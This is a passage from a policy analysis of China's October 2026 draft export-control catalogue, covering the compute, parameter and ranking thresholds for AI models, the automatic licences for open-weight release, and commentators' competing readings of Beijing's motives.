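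The last two ideas are about protecting property. An engineer who steals a model's weights for a foreign competitor harms the owner even if the model is harmless, and foreign investment doesn't make a model more useful to a bioterrorist. Limits on open models could serve either to protect property or to prevent such misuse. Trivium China described the talks as an attempt to balance several priorities, including the competitiveness of Chinese models and security risk.

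The July CNAS commentary described options under discussion that went as far as a ban on public release. According to Potkin, the legal experts raised that option in May. The officials had not settled the scope of any restrictions, and two sources said these might apply only to future models.

The companies kept publishing their models' weights. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights less than three weeks after Potkin's story, a day ahead of its own schedule. Cheung and Wang note that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Alibaba and Z.ai, which had both been at the meetings, also released weights. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max on August 3, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3. Either the officials had told the companies that they could release current models, or the officials had not yet decided. It seems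 less likely that they were indifferent to open release, since the commerce ministry itself had raised the subject at the meetings.

### What the ministries proposed in October

On October 16, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft revision of the export catalogue, the list of technologies whose export is prohibited or needs a licence. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 40 additions: 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The public could comment until November 15, and the final catalogue may differ from the draft.

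Three of the proposed prohibitions concern AI that the ministries consider especially sensitive. One covers technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and rewrite it so that security software no longer recognizes it. Another covers large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The third, as South Reviews describes it, covers high-performing agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.

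The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data", the next most sensitive category. It also includes the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank in the top ten in the world.

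The draft sets separate thresholds for agents. A company would need a licence to export technology that can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks with high accuracy, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. These skills worry people who fear losing control of AI, but they also made Manus worth $2 billion. The draft also restricts advanced chip designs and technology for computing clusters with 10,000 or more accelerator chips.

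The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the AI items the same day, saying that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, the defense industry and government systems. If "non-state actors" or malicious entities obtained it, the spokesperson said, they might endanger China and "the common security of humanity". The controls should prevent abuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control, the spokesperson said, repeating the phrase Xi had used in Shanghai.

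This is the best official evidence so far that Beijing worries about catastrophic misuse by people other than foreign governments. The worry over Mythos was mainly about Washington, while this explanation covers terrorists and criminals and comes with a proposed prohibition. A skeptic can still object that Beijing would give up hardly any revenue by prohibiting exports of tools that write malware, because few Chinese companies make money by selling them.

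### Whether an open release needs a licence

The spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. Publishing a restricted technology for the first time would count as an export, but it would be eligible for an "automatic licence" or similar conveniences, which are meant to let exporters go ahead more or less as soon as they report.

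So a developer would need a licence for the first open release of a restricted model, but could expect to get one on request. The spokesperson didn't mention a safety test as a condition. Automatic licensing presumably doesn't extend to the prohibited items, since nobody may export them.

Suppose Alibaba trains a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters, large enough to be restricted, and a foreign bank wants to use it. Based on the spokesperson's explanation, the rules would depend on how the bank gets access.

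- If Alibaba keeps the weights in China and the bank sends requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, the controls don't apply, because no restricted technology leaves the country.
- If Alibaba runs the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it is exporting the technology but can use an automatic licence, because officials consider the risk relatively controllable.
- If Alibaba installs the model on the bank's own servers, it needs an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse.
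- If Alibaba publishes the weights for everyone, it needs only an automatic licence.
- If the bank downloads the weights after that, the controls don't apply.

Alibaba would thus face more scrutiny for giving the weights to one known bank than for publishing them, and it could avoid that scrutiny by publishing them and letting the bank download them. The draft may therefore encourage open release in some cases, which people would not expect from a government trying to end it.

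Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. MOFCOM's notice applies the requirement to transfers of ownership, licences to use Chinese technology abroad, changes that put a foreigner in control of it, and anything else the ministry specifies. An open-source licence arguably permits use abroad, so the duty could cover the release of weights. But exporters must give the recipient, destination country and expected price on the registration form, and a company uploading weights to Hugging Face, unlike one selling a patent, has no particular recipient or price to enter.

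Moonshot soon faced this problem. A week after the notice, it promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had published them by November 5, while the registration requirement was in force. The model was large enough to be restricted and had not been public before. Moonshot may have registered, or it may have decided, with or without official advice, that uploading the weights didn't require registration. Either way, the ministry had a new reason to consider a particular model's release, which went ahead.

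### Which models meet the thresholds

South Reviews applied the thresholds to several Chinese models. Its list doesn't include GLM-5.3, but the model is a useful comparison.

| Model | Parameters | At least 2 trillion? | Top ten in the world? | Weights public by October 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
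| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Yes | Not needed | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | No | Uncertain | Yes |

Kimi K3 qualifies by rank as well as size, since AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families. South Reviews counts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the top ten, so the model would be restricted despite its smaller size. But the public-domain exemption covers all three models that South Reviews lists as open, because anyone could already download them. The controls would therefore affect only ERNIE 5.0 among the models in the table, and Baidu could still sell access to it from China.

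The training threshold is harder to check from outside. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 36 trillion tokens would need 6 × 50 billion × 36 trillion operations, or about 1.1 × 10^25. That is roughly a ninth of the threshold. The size condition can therefore cover large Chinese models that fall below the training threshold.

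Neither condition is a good measure of danger. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, yet it has less than a sixth of the parameters needed to qualify by size. An unpublished version might be restricted for its rank, if officials used a ranking that placed it high enough, or for its skill at finding software flaws. It might even be prohibited, since a model that can build complete attacks by itself generates malicious code in the ordinary sense of the term.

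This may make the malicious code item the most important one for open weights. If officials apply it to any general model that will write malware when asked, Chinese companies couldn't legally publish their strongest coding models without much better protections. If they apply it only to specialized tools, criminals can still download a general model and ask it for malware. The broad interpretation would suggest that Beijing is much more worried about misuse. But the automatic licence for open-source AI makes the narrow one more likely, because the ministries could hardly promote open models while prohibiting the best of them.

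### What the provisions are designed to do

The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and protect China's interests. Officials may have mentioned misuse because it sounds better abroad, so it helps to ask which goal each provision would serve.

| Provision | Guards national assets? | Prevents misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on technology for malicious code | Partly, since it has military value | Yes |
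| Licences for vulnerability discovery | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibition on models trained on core data | Yes | Very little |
| Prohibition on agents for defense and core government work | Yes | A little |
| Licences for the largest or highest-ranked models | Yes | Roughly |
| Licences for chip designs and large clusters | Yes | Very little |
| Free use of hosted access | Yes, since the weights stay in China | Partly, since the developer can monitor users |
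| Automatic licences for open release | No | No |

Most of the AI provisions make sense for a government guarding valuable technology, and only the one on malicious code is clearly better explained by concern about misuse. The ranking condition is especially hard to justify as a safety rule, because a Chinese model would drop out of the top ten if ten better models appeared elsewhere, yet it would be just as useful to a criminal. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting an asset, which loses its value when competitors have something better, but not for preventing harm, since an old method for making a weapon can still kill people.

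Outdated technology adds little marginal risk only if criminals can get the better models, so anyone who cites low marginal risk to defend the measured-risk reading is assuming that they can.

The solar items support the same conclusion about motive. Nobody fears that terrorists will misuse a better method for making solar cells, but Beijing has ordinary strategic and commercial reasons to restrict its export. The ministry mentions the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft and defense, and China leads the world in making it. The proposal also changes the solar comparison that Kotasthane and colleagues drew. China still doesn't restrict exports of solar panels, but it now wants to control the technology for making them, much as it leaves access to hosted models unrestricted while controlling transfers of the models themselves.

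The biomedicine items, by contrast, include a prohibition on exporting certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, which the spokesperson justified by national biosecurity and the health of all humanity. Officials were evidently willing to block technology exports because of the danger from pathogens. Yet when the spokesperson explained the AI items, the examples of misuse involved hacking, not biology. An open model that had learned a lot about pathogens could carry some of that knowledge abroad under an automatic licence. Laboratory technology is much more than knowledge, so the two cases aren't equivalent, but it is surprising that the spokesperson didn't connect them.

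Automatic licences for open release serve neither goal in the table, because published weights are available to China's competitors and to anyone who wants to misuse them. The ministry's stated reason is to support an open-source ecosystem, and it also promises easier exports to members of WAICO, the organization Xi launched in July. This is what we would expect if the strategic reading is right. The spokesperson says the ministries consulted major companies beforehand, so developers that depend on open release may also have argued for the exemption.

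Officials would at least get notice of each release and could call a company about a model that worried them. This improves on K3's release, when no rule clearly required Moonshot to tell anyone. But a report filed just before the upload gives officials little time to test a model, and the spokesperson didn't say that anyone would test one.

### How observers interpret the draft

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The shift is only potential because the exemptions leave open developers almost as free as before. But the ministries have now classed the first publication of a restricted model as an export. If they later wanted to stop such releases, they could replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one, without creating a new system or having to explain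 why publishing a file counts as sending technology abroad.

AsiaOne saw less of a threat to the developers, noting that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of sensitive transfers. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics similarly said in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) that in most cases export control doesn't mean an export ban.

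Others saw the draft as a move in the trade war. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thought it showed how fragile the truce with Washington was and warned that the United States might retaliate. Xi had recently visited the United States, and the two governments had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. In September they had also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. The trade explanation fits the draft's mixture of AI, medicine and solar power well, because China can use all three in negotiations. It doesn't explain why the commerce ministry had been discussing limits on AI models with companies since June, well before the visit. The ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country.

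Chinese commentators gave both motives and saw no tension between them. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the economist Cui Fan said the catalogue would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technologies, while Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry website, stressed preventing proliferation and harm to international peace. South Reviews said the draft began a period that puts "technological sovereignty" first and would give China bargaining power in talks on governing AI. Because these are commentaries in Chinese media on a government policy, they are better evidence of how Beijing wants people to understand the draft than of how officials reached it.

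Beijing's motives for the draft were probably mixed. A model that can attack American infrastructure can also attack Chinese infrastructure, so a government could want both to deny foreigners a weapon and to keep criminals from misusing it. The US order restricting Anthropic's models in June was just as hard to attribute to one motive. But if fear of misuse had been the main reason for the draft, exempting open release would be very strange, because it is the one form of access that no developer can monitor or withdraw.

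As Webster notes, observers have predicted a more closed system ever since DeepSeek released R1, but the open releases have continued, including after the ministries published the draft. On November 21, more than a month after the draft, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), in the party's newspaper, People's Daily, opened with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and called it the largest open model in the world. The article celebrated the industry ministry's figure of 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and said openness gives developing countries frontier capabilities at low cost. It mentioned neither the export controls nor possible misuse of the models.
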